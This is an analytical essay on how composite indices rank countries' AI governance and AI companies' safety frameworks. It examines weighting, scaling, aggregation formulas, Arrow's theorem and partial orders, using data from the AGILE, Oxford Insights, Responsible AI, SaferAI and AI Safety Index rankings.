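In the previous edition, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave the United States 72.3 and China 68.5. They attribute China's move ahead of the United States in 2025 mainly to a more lenient American approach to AI legislation. For example, they say the repeal of Executive Order 14110, a 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI, lowered an American indicator score because the country was still drafting new comprehensive legislation. They also say China's policies were more consistent and stable.

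This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the legislation indicators carry little weight. If the US fell from 100 to 50 on comprehensive legislation, its total would drop by only 0.6 points. Even a fall from 100 to 0 on all three legislation indicators would lower its total by 3.6 points, slightly less than its 3.8-point lead in 2024. The more lenient approach may have lowered other American scores too, but the appendix further complicates the explanation by using the United States as its example of a country that scores 100 because it has a comprehensive AI law in force and others in preparation.

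Changes to the index probably contributed to the swap. Adding 26 countries shifted the averages used to calculate every scaled score. The team also added indicators for public trust in AI and for what people expect from using it, and Chinese respondents to the survey it used were much more positive than American ones. Nobody can tell how much of the swap reflects policy without recalculating the 2025 scores by the 2024 method.

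The same national programme funded the 2024 edition, in which the United States came first, so Chinese funding alone may not explain the result. Another Chinese team, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University, published its *Global AI Governance Index (2026)* in July 2026. It ranked the United States first and China second, according to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026).

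### Should governance match development?

Zeng and colleagues base the index on the principle that "the level of governance should match the level of development." In the 2024 edition they explain that too little governance lets AI harm society, while too much stifles innovation. On this view, a country with little AI needs less governance than one with a large AI industry.

An average of the pillars can't measure how well a country's governance matches its AI development. Suppose two countries have identical scores for environment and effectiveness, but one has 90 for development and 30 for instruments, while the other has 60 for both. They get the same total, although only the second has governance that matches its development. If the second country then raised its development score to 90 without any new governance, its total would rise by 7.5 points, even though its governance would now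 lag behind its industry. Excessive governance also raises the total, since every extra instrument adds points. The team considers mismatches when it sorts the countries into four types, but these types don't affect the ranking.

### What the development pillar does to the comparison

Zeng and colleagues publish average pillar scores for high-income countries and for upper-middle- and lower-middle-income countries combined. Each pillar counts for a quarter of the total score, so the difference between the two groups' totals is easy to break down by pillar.

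| Pillar | High-income | Other countries | Gap | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI development level | 48 | 24 | 24 | 6.00 |
| Governance environment | 71 | 72 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Governance instruments | 58 | 38 | 20 | 5.00 |
| Governance effectiveness | 43 | 46 | −3 | −0.75 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 10 | 10.00 |

The high-income countries lead by 10 points in the total score. Without the development pillar, the averages would be 57.3 and 52.0, a lead of only 5.3 points. Nearly half of the lead therefore comes from including research, infrastructure and industry in a governance score. The instruments pillar is more relevant to readers who only want to know which countries have more laws, standards and oversight bodies, and its gap is 20 points, twice as large as in the total.

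Scores for governance environment are nearly tied because high-income countries generally have stronger public institutions but also more recorded AI incidents, and the two roughly cancel out.

These averages don't quite fit the method in the appendix, where the team reports readjusting dimension scores to a mean of 50, except those based on surveys or governance instruments. The development and environment pillars should then average about 50 across all the countries, but both income groups average below 50 on development and above 70 on environment. The team may have taken a further step that the appendix leaves out, and an outsider following the instructions would probably get different scores.

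### Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index

The consultancy Oxford Insights asks how far a government can use AI to benefit the public. For its Government AI Readiness Index 2025, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) scored 195 countries on 69 indicators, grouped into 14 dimensions and six pillars. Governance is only one pillar. The others are policy capacity, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion (roughly, the strength of the AI industry and its workforce), and resilience to the changes AI brings.

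| Country | Overall rank | Governance | AI infrastructure | Development and diffusion | Public sector adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 82.5 | 91.8 | 88.2 | 92.9 |
| Singapore | 7 | 78.3 | 74.5 | 64.2 | 92.5 |
| China | 8 | 91.1 | 78.4 | 74.7 | 49.0 |
| Denmark | 11 | 94.0 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 85.3 |
| Ireland | 17 | 94.6 | 64.7 | 56.9 | 74.1 |
| Jordan | 63 | 69.6 | 48.3 | 35.5 | 80.0 |
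| Nigeria | 70 | 78.1 | 39.1 | 39.5 | 47.5 |
| Rwanda | 74 | 78.8 | 33.9 | 29.4 | 53.6 |

The United States ranks first overall but 27th on governance. It leads on infrastructure and on development and diffusion, by more than 13 points each. Ireland has the highest governance score but ranks 17th overall. Rwanda scores slightly higher than Singapore on governance but ranks 67 places lower overall.

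A plain average of the six pillars would put Denmark fifth, but the published ranking puts it eleventh. The six countries that are behind Denmark in the plain average but ahead of it in the published ranking (the Netherlands, Germany, Singapore, China, Australia and Norway) all score higher than Denmark on infrastructure and on development and diffusion. This is what one would expect if those two pillars had more weight than the others.

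Iida and colleagues think China's eighth place understates its capabilities, because the government discloses little about its projects and outsiders can't easily get data on how it uses AI. This lack of data may explain part of China's low score for public sector adoption. By contrast, missing data doesn't necessarily lower a country's score in the AGILE Index, because the team fills the gaps from the country's other results.

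Oxford Insights released its Government AI Readiness Index in December 2025 with incorrect scores and rankings, and replaced it in January. Before the correction, BusinessWorld's *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index* (2025) reported that the Philippines ranked 49th; its corrected rank is 43rd. Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan climbs global AI readiness ranking* also uses the first release, which ranked Kazakhstan 60th instead of 58th.

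Oxford Insights also has ties to governments it ranks. Its chief executive writes that the team has helped many of them explore how to use AI, and the firm invites countries to submit evidence for the next edition. A government that submits evidence may score better than one that does the same things but submits none.

### The Global Index on Responsible AI

The Global Center on AI Governance, a research organization in South Africa, starts from human rights. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, set out its method for 135 countries, which uses 38 indicators:

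- Seventeen cover AI policy on subjects such as children's rights, human oversight, redress and public procurement. Researchers record whether a policy is binding and whether it comes with a budget, a responsible body and monitoring.
- Five cover the part that civil society organizations play.
- Fifteen cover conditions that help or hinder responsible AI, such as the rule of law, the price of devices and the share of low-carbon energy.
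- One records whether the government itself uses AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk. A country loses points from its final score if there is credible evidence that it does.

This index deducts points from governments for the wrong kind of AI use, whereas Oxford Insights' generally gives them readiness points for using AI. Zawya's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, a press release for this index, identifies AI in public services as the area where countries do worst.

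The methodology also includes tests of how much the results depend on the team's modelling choices, while the AGILE appendix has no such tests. Governments paid for this index too. Most of the support came from Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's foreign ministry (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026, *Global Index on Responsible AI*).

### The same countries in different indices

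Oxford Insights' index ranks Jordan 63rd and Nigeria 70th. The Global Index on Responsible AI reverses their order. Nigeria is 38th and first in Africa, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress*, and Jordan is 49th, according to Jordan News' *Jordan Ranks Second Regionally and 49th Globally in the Responsible AI Index*. Oxford Insights' pillar scores help explain the reversal. Nigeria scores higher on governance and policy capacity, but Jordan scores higher on infrastructure and much higher on public sector adoption.

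South Africa's rank also differs between indices. It ranks eleventh in the Lawyers Hub's index but first in Sub-Saharan Africa in Oxford Insights' index, where it has the region's best infrastructure score.

The Netherlands does well on rights and readiness but less well in the AGILE Index. The Global Center on AI Governance (2024) ranked it first in the initial edition of its index, and Oxford Insights ranks it fourth. In the AGILE Index, it scores between 50 and 60, in the second of three tiers. The editions are from different years, so part of the difference could be due to real change in the Netherlands.

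### Governance, wealth, capability or paper?

Richer countries tend to score higher in the AGILE Index. Zeng and colleagues called the correlation with GDP per capita strong in 2024, when the index covered 14 countries, and generally positive in 2025, when it covered 40. They conclude that economic development supports governance. That is plausible, since regulators and technical staff cost money, but part of the correlation is built into the index. It measures the general quality of government partly with the Human Development Index, which includes income per person. It also counts private investment, data centres and supercomputers, which rich countries can obtain more easily.

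In 2024, China and India scored well above what their GDP per capita would suggest. Zeng and colleagues attribute this partly to the two countries' AI development, along with their high scores for effectiveness. The United States and China lead both the AGILE Index and the Global AI Innovation Index 2026, which comes from a Chinese state research institute and measures only capability. Liu (2026) reports in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* that the United States scored 78.44 points on the innovation index and China 60.49, with the third country 20.5 points behind China.

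However, the indices measure more than wealth and industry. The 20-point gap on AGILE's instruments pillar comes mostly from yes-or-no questions about strategies, laws and institutions, so countries don't earn points there directly for having a large economy. Some of the gap reflects EU membership, because the EU's AI Act gives each member the same credit. In Oxford Insights' index, wealthy Monaco scores 57.4 on governance, below Rwanda's 78.8.

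It is unclear whether the governance scores describe more than documents. All 40 countries in the AGILE Index have an AI strategy, so the indicator for having one doesn't distinguish between them. The 2024 edition had an indicator for the size of a country's AI budget. The 2025 edition drops it from the strategy dimension and instead checks whether the strategy discusses ethics, which costs a government much less than funding AI. None of the 43 indicators counts inspections, fines or court rulings under AI laws. The effectiveness pillar relies partly on public optimism about AI, which tends to be higher in poorer countries. People may be optimistic because their government manages AI well, or because they haven't yet seen much harm from it.

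Oxford Insights' policy capacity pillar raises a similar doubt. Egypt, Serbia and the United Kingdom all score 100 on it, while Switzerland scores 39. These scores make more sense if the pillar mostly rewards detailed national AI plans than if it measures how well governments carry out policy.

The Global Index on Responsible AI goes furthest in separating promises from action. Some 126 of its 135 governments have made a commitment of some kind, but the average score is only about 35 out of 100. Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation for 55% of active frameworks overall and 45% in the Global South. Binding instruments covered 22% of cases with an active framework in the Global South and 58% in the Global North. An index that gave equal credit for every framework would therefore overstate what governments have put into practice, especially in poorer countries.

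## How do weights and aggregation formulas change a ranking?

The OECD handbook, written jointly with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, divides the construction of an index into ten steps. The early steps cover what to measure, which data to use and how to fill gaps, and the last ones cover breaking the index down into its parts, comparing it with other measures and presenting it. In the steps between, which produce the ranking, the makers put the scores on a common scale, choose weights and a formula for combining them, and test how much the result depends on these choices.

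SaferAI's scores for Anthropic and OpenAI are a good test case because the companies are one point apart overall and each leads on two of the four dimensions. The table below also shows the range of scores among all twelve companies and the combined best scores, which Stelling and colleagues call the peer ceiling.

| Dimension | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead | Range among the twelve | Peer ceiling |
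|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26 | 32 | −6 | 7 to 32 | 47 |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21 | 28 | −7 | 5 to 28 | 39 |
| Treating risks | 41 | 38 | +3 | 5 to 41 | 54 |
| Governing risks | 49 | 35 | +14 | 7 to 49 | 75 |

### Scaling

The handbook lists nine ways to put indicators on a common scale. Three of them are easy to apply to these scores:

- **Min-max scaling:** (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest). The worst case gets 0 and the best gets 1.
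- **z-scores:** (x − mean) / standard deviation. The average case gets 0, and a case one standard deviation above it gets 1.
- **Distance to a reference:** x / reference value. The reference can be a target, a leading country or an average.

Min-max scaling can exaggerate small differences between cases on an indicator, and one extreme value can squeeze all the other scores together. Extreme values also have a large influence on z-scores, which become hard to compare between years if the mean and standard deviation change.

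SaferAI did not need to rescale its scores because they were already percentages. If it had rescaled the dimensions before taking a plain average, OpenAI would have come first under all three methods.

| Scaling before averaging | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 33.3 |
| Min-max, over the twelve companies | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| z-scores, over the twelve companies | 1.45 | 1.53 |
| Share of the peer ceiling | 0.63 | 0.64 |

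The order changes because the companies' scores are more spread out on governance than on risk analysis. Anthropic's 14-point lead on governance is 33% of the 42-point range, and OpenAI's seven-point lead on risk analysis is 30% of the 23-point range, so the two leads count almost equally after min-max scaling.

Leaving the scores unscaled, as SaferAI does, assumes that a percentage point in governance is worth as much as a percentage point in analysis. Min-max scaling assumes instead that the gap between the worst and best companies is worth the same on every dimension. The data can't show which assumption is right, but SaferAI's choice has the practical advantage that a company's score changes only when its own framework or the rater's judgement of it changes.

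### Weights are rates of exchange

Most composite indices use a weighted arithmetic mean:

index = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ, where the weights add up to 1

If testing has a weight of 40% and disclosure 20%, a company that loses one point on testing can make up for it with two points on disclosure. In general, one point on dimension i is worth wᵢ/wⱼ points on dimension j. The trade-off depends on how the scores are scaled. With equal weights on SaferAI's original scores, one point of analysis is worth one point of governance. If the scores are first min-max scaled, equal weights make one original point of analysis worth 42/23, or about 1.8, original points of governance.

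People usually choose weights according to how important they think each indicator is. In the budget allocation method, for example, experts do this by dividing a fixed number of points among the indicators. The handbook, drawing on work by Munda and Nardo, calls this an inconsistency, because the formula uses the weights as trade-offs between indicators. It would be better to ask the experts how many points of disclosure they would give up for one more point of testing.

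The ranking of Anthropic and OpenAI depends on the weight given to governance. Let g be that weight, with the other three dimensions sharing the rest equally. Anthropic's lead is then 14g − (10/3)(1 − g), which is zero when g is 10/52, or about 19%. OpenAI leads at any lower weight. At 10%, for instance, it is ahead by 32.9 to 31.3. SaferAI's equal weights put governance at 25%, so Anthropic leads, but a reader who thinks written governance rules are weak evidence of a company's conduct could easily prefer a weight below 19%.

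A dimension's weight also doesn't determine how strongly it influences the ranking. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) measures a variable's influence by the share of the index's variance that would disappear, on average, if that variable were held fixed. If the variable and the index have a linear relationship, this share equals the square of their correlation.

They illustrate the problem with a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. Suppose the three are uncorrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the others a variance of 1. The squared correlation with the index is 0.78 for publications and 0.11 for each of the others, so the dean is ranking people mainly by publications. Standardizing the variables corrects for unequal variances but not for correlations between the variables. If teaching and administration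 correlate at 0.7 with each other and not at all with publications, the squared correlation with the index is 0.66 for each of them and 0.23 for publications. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publications.

Paruolo and colleagues found similar gaps between weight and influence in published indices. The 2009 Human Development Index (HDI), the United Nations' measure of health, education and income, weighted its four indicators from 11% to 33%, but all four had about the same influence. The Index of African Governance weighted each of its five pillars at 20%, yet the rule of law had more influence than the other four. The Sustainable Society Index gave two pillars the same weight, but holding one fixed would reduce the variance of the index's scores by 67% and holding the other fixed by only 9%. Negative correlations between the pillars caused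 this difference.

Changing the weights often can't give each indicator its intended influence. When Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would do so, most of the indices they tried needed some negative weights, meaning that a better score on those indicators would lower the total.

The same check on SaferAI's twelve companies gives squared correlations with the plain average of 0.79 for treatment, 0.70 for governance, 0.67 for identification and 0.60 for analysis. The imbalance is mild, and twelve companies are too few for precise figures, but a company's rank depends somewhat more on how it promises to treat risks than the equal weights suggest.

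### Counting the same thing twice

If two indicators measure the same thing, that thing gets the combined weight of both. The invented companies Alder and Birch score 9 and 4 for testing and 3 and 7 for disclosure, so Alder leads by 6.0 to 5.5 on average. If the rater splits disclosure into two indicators, such as publishing test results and publishing incident reports, and each company keeps its disclosure score on both, the averages become 5.0 for Alder and 6.0 for Birch. Birch now leads, though neither company has changed, because disclosure makes up two thirds of the total weight instead of half.

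Index makers often drop one of two highly correlated indicators or give the pair less weight. The OECD handbook warns against doing this on the basis of correlation alone. In an index of business use of the internet, for example, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. The two indicators could measure the same thing, or they could measure separate stages of adopting a technology that usually go together. A high correlation is a reason to check for overlap, but index makers have to judge for themselves which explanation is right.

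Double counting can also happen between dimensions. In the AI Safety Index, reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud some credit under Safety Frameworks for signing relevant commitments. The voluntary codes a company has signed are also an indicator under Information Sharing, so the same signature may raise two of the six domain grades.

### How far strengths make up for weaknesses

Compensability is the extent to which a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another. An arithmetic mean allows it without limit. The weighted geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them, with the weights as exponents:

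index = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₖ^wₖ

With four equal weights, the geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the scores. The minimum, index = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₖ), allows no compensation because only the lowest score counts.

The handbook compares one country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 with another that scores 6 on all four indicators. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6, and their minimums are 1 and 6. One more point on the second indicator would raise the uneven country's geometric mean by 19% and the even country's by only 4%. A government that wanted to climb a ranking based on geometric means would therefore have more reason to improve its lowest scores.

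Three pairs of neighbours in SaferAI's ranking trade places under the geometric mean.

| Company | Four scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26, 21, 41, 49 | 34.3 | 32.4 | 21 |
| OpenAI | 32, 28, 38, 35 | 33.3 | 33.0 | 28 |
| Microsoft | 7, 13, 28, 25 | 18.3 | 15.9 | 7 |
| Amazon | 11, 16, 23, 21 | 17.8 | 17.1 | 11 |
| xAI | 22, 21, 5, 16 | 16.0 | 13.9 | 5 |
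| NVIDIA | 14, 11, 14, 23 | 15.5 | 14.9 | 11 |

In each pair, the company with the more uneven scores falls behind. xAI has the clearest weakness, scoring only 5% for treating risks. A framework that identifies dangers reasonably well but hardly commits the company to any safeguards offers little protection, so there is a good argument for limiting how much high scores can offset low ones. The argument is weaker for Anthropic and OpenAI, since neither has a score close to zero. Their geometric means are also so close that rounding in the published dimension scores could account for OpenAI's lead.

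The minimum treats 21% for analysis as worse than 35% for governance, but analysis may be harder to score well on. Its peer ceiling is 39%, compared with 75% for governance. Both companies score lowest on analysis, so the minimum compares them on that dimension alone.

The scaling method also has to suit the aggregation formula. Min-max scaling gives the lowest-scoring company on each dimension a zero, and a single zero makes a geometric mean zero. xAI, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere would all score zero overall, although their original averages range from about 8 to 18. Z-scores don't work with a geometric mean either, because half or more of them can be negative. Dividing each dimension by a fixed number, such as its peer ceiling, can't change the order of the geometric means, because it multiplies every company's result by the same factor.

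Raters sometimes want a high score to compensate for a low one. For some criteria, Stelling and colleagues use the higher of two scores, because a company can reach the same goal by different routes. For example, a company that gets rigorous evaluations from outsiders can earn full marks without doing them itself, whereas averaging the two scores would lower its mark.

### The trade-offs in the Human Development Index

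In 2010, the HDI's makers switched from an arithmetic to a geometric mean of life expectancy, education and income so that a country could less easily offset a poor result on one with a good result on another. Paruolo and colleagues recalculated the 2010 index with an arithmetic mean and found that the relative influence of the three dimensions stayed the same. But the switch did change how much of one dimension makes up for a loss in another, which is the subject of the economist Ravallion's 2010 World Bank paper, *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*.

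The new formula is (life × education × income)^(1/3), with each dimension on a scale from 0 to 1. For small changes, the loss of income points that offsets a one-point gain in life expectancy equals the income score divided by the life expectancy score. In a country that scores 0.6 for life expectancy and 0.2 for income, each point gained in life expectancy offsets a loss of only a third of a point of income. In a country that scores 0.9 on both, it offsets a full point. Measured in income points, the same improvement in life expectancy therefore counts three times as much in the richer country, a result few people would deliberately choose. The old formula gave life expectancy and income equal weights, so a point of one offset a point of the other in every country.

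Under a geometric mean, the exchange rate between SaferAI's scores would also vary by company. One point of analysis would be worth 2.3 points of governance at Anthropic (49/21) but only 1.25 at OpenAI (35/28). A company could defend that difference, since Anthropic scores lower than OpenAI on analysis and higher on governance. But a rater who chooses the formula to limit how far a high score can offset a low one should also check how it affects the exchange rates.

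### Averaging letter grades

On the Future of Life Institute's grade-point scale, raising a grade from F to D− adds 0.7 points, about twice the 0.3 or 0.4 that each later step adds.

These distances can decide which company ranks higher. A company with an A and an F has the same average, 2.0, as one with two Cs. If a rater sets an F further below a C, the company with two Cs moves ahead. If a rater instead considers an A exceptional and makes it worth 5, the company with the A and the F moves ahead.

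In the July 2026 edition, the numerical distances between letter grades matter very little. Sorted from best to worst, Z.ai's six grades are C−, D, D−, F, F and F, and xAI's are D, D, D−, F, F and F. Z.ai's first grade is higher and the rest are the same, so Z.ai has the higher average under any conversion that keeps the letters in order. The same check confirms the order of every other pair except Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, whose letters give the opposite order to their published scores. The check covers only the published letters, not the reviewers' individual grades behind the official scores.

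The check still relies on the assumption that a letter means the same in every domain, because sorting the grades treats a D for Current Harms the same as a D for Information Sharing. The order could change if reviewers mark some domains more strictly than others, or if one domain matters more.

### Arrow's theorem

If raters don't trust the distances between scores, they could use only the order of the companies on each dimension. This turns the construction of an index into an election in which the dimensions vote and the companies are the candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule of this kind can meet four reasonable conditions at once. Applied to an index, they are:

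- **Unrestricted domain.** Whatever orders the dimensions produce, the rule gives a complete overall order without cycles.
- **Unanimity.** If one company is ahead of another on every dimension, it is ahead overall.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The overall order of two companies depends only on their order on each dimension, and never on a third company.
- **No dictator.** No single dimension decides the order in all cases, whatever the others show.

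The theorem holds whenever there are at least three companies and two dimensions. Adding a third dimension to the invented companies shows how the problem arises.

| Company | Testing | Disclosure | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Birch | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Cedar | 7 | 1 | 8 |

Under majority rule, one company ranks above another if it is ahead on most dimensions. Alder beats Cedar on testing and disclosure, Cedar beats Birch on testing and security, and Birch beats Alder on disclosure and security. These results form a cycle with no first place, so majority rule violates the first condition.

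Another method, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Borda, awards points for places. With two points for first place and one for second, Alder, Birch and Cedar get three points each. Borda's rule never produces a cycle, but it violates independence. In an example from the OECD handbook, seven indicators rank four countries, a to d, which get 13, 12, 11 and 6 points. If d, the weakest country, is removed, the other three get 6, 7 and 8 points, which reverses their order.

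The handbook recommends a third method when weights are supposed to express importance. This method scores every possible ranking by adding up the indicators' support for its ordering of each pair of countries, then picks the ranking with the most support. A weight then acts as a number of votes, rather than as the rate at which a gain on one indicator offsets a loss on another. The handbook advises against giving any dimension more than half of the votes, since it would then become a dictator in Arrow's sense. The method ignores how large a lead is, and several rankings can tie. The number of possible rankings also grows very quickly, reaching 479,001,600 for SaferAI's twelve companies.

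SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute and the AGILE Index all avoid the theorem's conclusion by using the distances between scores and treating them as comparable across dimensions. Averaging the scores of the three invented companies gives 5.7 for Birch, 5.3 for Cedar and 4.7 for Alder, so there is no cycle. This method requires defending the claim that three points of testing are worth three points of security, which is the same claim about exchange rates as before.

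Even when scales are comparable, the order of two entries can depend on which others are in the sample. This can happen in the AGILE Index, where a country's scores depend on the sample. It can't happen on SaferAI's fixed scale, where the order of two companies depends only on their own scores, but it would happen to SaferAI's leaders under min-max scaling. If the sample were only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, Anthropic would lead OpenAI by 0.73 to 0.71. If Cohere were added, OpenAI would lead by 0.89 to 0.86, although Cohere has the lowest overall score of all twelve companies.

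### Testing how firm a ranking is

Because many of these choices are open to dispute, the handbook recommends varying them and reporting how the results change. Uncertainty analysis measures how much the scores and ranks move when the data, scaling, weights and formula vary within reasonable limits. Sensitivity analysis identifies which of these choices causes most of the movement.

The handbook applies five weighting methods to 23 countries in the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations index from 2001. Finland ranks first under all five. South Korea ranks fifth with equal weights but second with weights from the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare the indicators two at a time. Norway ranks anywhere from fifth to sixteenth. Readers could safely rely on Finland's rank, but Norway's depends heavily on the weighting method.

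*The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which rates how prepared countries are for the possibility that AI becomes sentient, tests how its ranking changes with different weights and a different aggregation formula. Changing the weights of its two heaviest categories by five percentage points kept the rank correlation with the original order above 0.99 and moved at most two jurisdictions to another tier. Replacing the arithmetic mean with a geometric mean gave a correlation of 0.982 and moved jurisdictions by 1.13 places on average. A much more extreme set of weights still gave a correlation of 0.957 but moved ten jurisdictions to another tier.

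High correlations like these can hide a change at the top of a ranking. SaferAI's rankings under the arithmetic and geometric means have a rank correlation of 0.98, and companies move by only half a place on average, but a different company comes first. The correlation measures agreement across the whole list, so it can mislead a journalist or buyer who cares only about the top.

If all possible sets of four weights are equally likely, Anthropic has a higher arithmetic mean than OpenAI in about 57% of them. Its lead is also sensitive to individual judgements. An average criterion makes up about 1.5% of the total, so raising a score from 25% to 50%, one step on SaferAI's scale, adds about 0.4 points. Three such changes in OpenAI's favour would put it first, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might disagree about these steps. This suggests that the two frameworks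 are about equally strong overall but have different strengths. G42, in third place, does not come near the top two under any formula or scaling method tried here.

### The case for choosing weights anyway

The OECD handbook accepts that nobody can find objectively correct weights, but argues that a composite index can still be valid if its makers are open about their aims and methods. Critics can then substitute their own weights, as with SaferAI's four scores. However, Paruolo and colleagues quote a report in which the economists Stiglitz, Sen and Fitoussi observe that index makers often publish their weights clearly but seldom explain or justify the value judgements behind them.

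Raters can also collect weights systematically instead of guessing them. Conjoint analysis shows people sets of alternatives with different scores, asks which they prefer, and estimates from their choices how much of one indicator they would trade for another. These estimates suit an arithmetic mean well because its weights are trade-offs. The method requires a large sample, and the results depend on who takes part and how the questions are worded. Budget allocation is simpler, but according to the handbook it is unsuitable for more than about ten to twelve indicators because experts start to contradict themselves. For an index with 37 or 65 indicators, raters would have to collect weights for groups of indicators instead.

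The "benefit of the doubt" approach gives each country the weights that maximize its score, so no government can complain of unfair weighting. But if the rater sets no limits on the weights, too many countries tie for first place. In a ranking of AI developers, for example, Anthropic's score could depend entirely on governance and OpenAI's entirely on identification, and both would get the top score.

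The strongest defence of weighting is that decisions involve trade-offs whether or not anyone writes them down. A foundation that gives its one grant for the best safety framework to Anthropic has treated 14 points on governance and 3 on treatment as worth at least 6 points on identification and 7 on analysis. If it chooses by discussion, it still makes that trade-off, but outsiders will find it harder to see or challenge. With published weights, the foundation at least has to apply the same trade-off to the next applicant.

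This defence works only where someone has to make an overall choice and the scores are fit to combine. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies of language model evaluation and examined the public evidence on ten models. They argue for reporting a model's abilities, the robustness of its behaviour and its developer's disclosures separately. One reason is that developers test with different methods, and the success rate of an attack on a model's safeguards depends on details such as the number of attempts allowed. Weighting cannot correct for this, because two such rates may not measure the same thing. Their audit of the ten models is exploratory, so it is better evidence that the data are hard to compare than that any particular composite score has misled readers.

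## How much can be compared without choosing weights?

Raters can put some cases in order without choosing any weights. Case A dominates case B if A is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. A then has the higher weighted mean under any positive weights. Of the three invented companies, Alder (9 for testing, 3 for disclosure) dominates Cedar (7 and 1). Birch (4 and 7) scores lower than both on testing but higher on disclosure, so its rank depends on the weights.

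### Partial orders and how to draw them

A partial order leaves some pairs of cases unranked. Two cases are incomparable if each is better than the other on at least one dimension. The order is still consistent, meaning that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.

A partial order is usually drawn as a Hasse diagram, which *Partial Orders in Applied Sciences* (2011), a special issue of a statistics journal, calls an extremely useful tool. The diagram places each case above the ones it dominates and joins them with lines, leaving out any line that follows from the others. A dominates B if a path leads from A to B going only downwards. Alder would be above Cedar with a line between them, and Birch would have no lines.

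A composite score ranks even incomparable cases, which hides the conflict between their dimensions. *Partial Order as Decision Support between Statistics and Multicriteria Decision Analyses* gives an example from data on children's well-being. Ireland stayed at the top under three different sets of weights despite doing very badly on one of the three indicators, so a minister who read only the composite score would miss that weakness.

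Dominance suits letter grades because it uses only their order. Maggino and Fattore find the usual ways of combining ordinal indicators unsatisfactory in many respects and propose partial orders instead.

### Sen on incomplete rankings

Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, argues that a comparison can succeed without identifying the best option. He calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other option is better. In a complete ranking, every maximal option is also optimal, but a partial order can have several maximal options and no optimal one.

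Sen imagines a man, Ashraf, who can prevent only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf may be unable to rank the two, however hard he reasons. But he can be sure that either loss is better than the destruction of all of Iraq, so he has good reason to accept one of them to prevent that destruction.

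SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks have the same structure. No company dominates Anthropic or OpenAI, and at least one of these two dominates each of the other ten. Both are therefore maximal, but neither is optimal. A foundation with one grant for the best framework could rule out the other ten without using weights, then choose either Anthropic or OpenAI.

This weakens the argument that every choice reveals a trade-off. The foundation could pick Anthropic without believing that Anthropic's lead on governance outweighs OpenAI's lead on analysis. Sen makes this point with Buridan's ass, which starved because it couldn't tell which of two haystacks was better, though either would have saved it. Still, OpenAI might reasonably ask why it lost, and the foundation would have no good answer.

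Incomparable options are not the same as equal ones. If Anthropic and OpenAI were equal, one more point for OpenAI on identifying risks would make it the better of the two. But without weights, neither would rank above the other even then, because Anthropic would still lead on treating and governing risks. Lacking a common unit doesn't by itself make options incomparable. As Sen points out, someone who loves bananas and hates apples can choose between them without measuring both in the same unit.

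He also distinguishes assertive incompleteness, which remains after all the reasoning is done, from tentative incompleteness, which more information or thought could remove. SaferAI scores Meta above xAI on three dimensions, by 1, 6 and 15 points, and below it by 1 point on governance. Rechecking one or two criteria could settle which company ranks higher, but it would not settle how much weight a company's record of harm should have against its testing.

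### The July 2026 grades without weights

The nine companies in the AI Safety Index make 36 pairs. In 31 of those pairs, one company dominates the other on reviewers' letter grades in the six domains, as this Hasse diagram shows.

```
             Anthropic
                 |
              OpenAI
                 |
          Google DeepMind
            /         \
         Meta     Alibaba Cloud
         /  \           |
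        /    \        Z.ai
       /      \       /
     xAI      DeepSeek
        \      /
         Mistral
```

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take the first three places in that order, and each has a better letter grade than all six other companies in every domain. That accounts for 21 pairs. Another ten pairs are among the lower six, where Mistral comes last.

The table lists the five open pairs. The last column shows the weight Current Harms would need to reverse each pair's order if the other five domains shared the rest equally. Its weight is now one sixth, or about 17%.

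| Ahead with equal weights | Behind | Where the company behind has the better letter | Weight of Current Harms that reverses the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Z.ai | Current Harms | Above 44% |
| Meta | Alibaba Cloud | Current Harms | Above 39% |
| xAI | DeepSeek | Current Harms | Above 36% |
| Z.ai | xAI | Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks | Below 11% |
| Alibaba Cloud | xAI | Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks | Below 3.5% |

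On the grade-point scale, Meta trails Z.ai by 1.0 on Current Harms (D− against C−) and leads by an average of 0.78 across the other five domains. If c is the weight of Current Harms, Meta's overall lead is 0.78(1 − c) − c, so Z.ai overtakes Meta only if c exceeds 0.78/1.78, or about 44%. The order of Z.ai and xAI is much less secure, since lowering the weight of Current Harms from 17% to 10% changes it.

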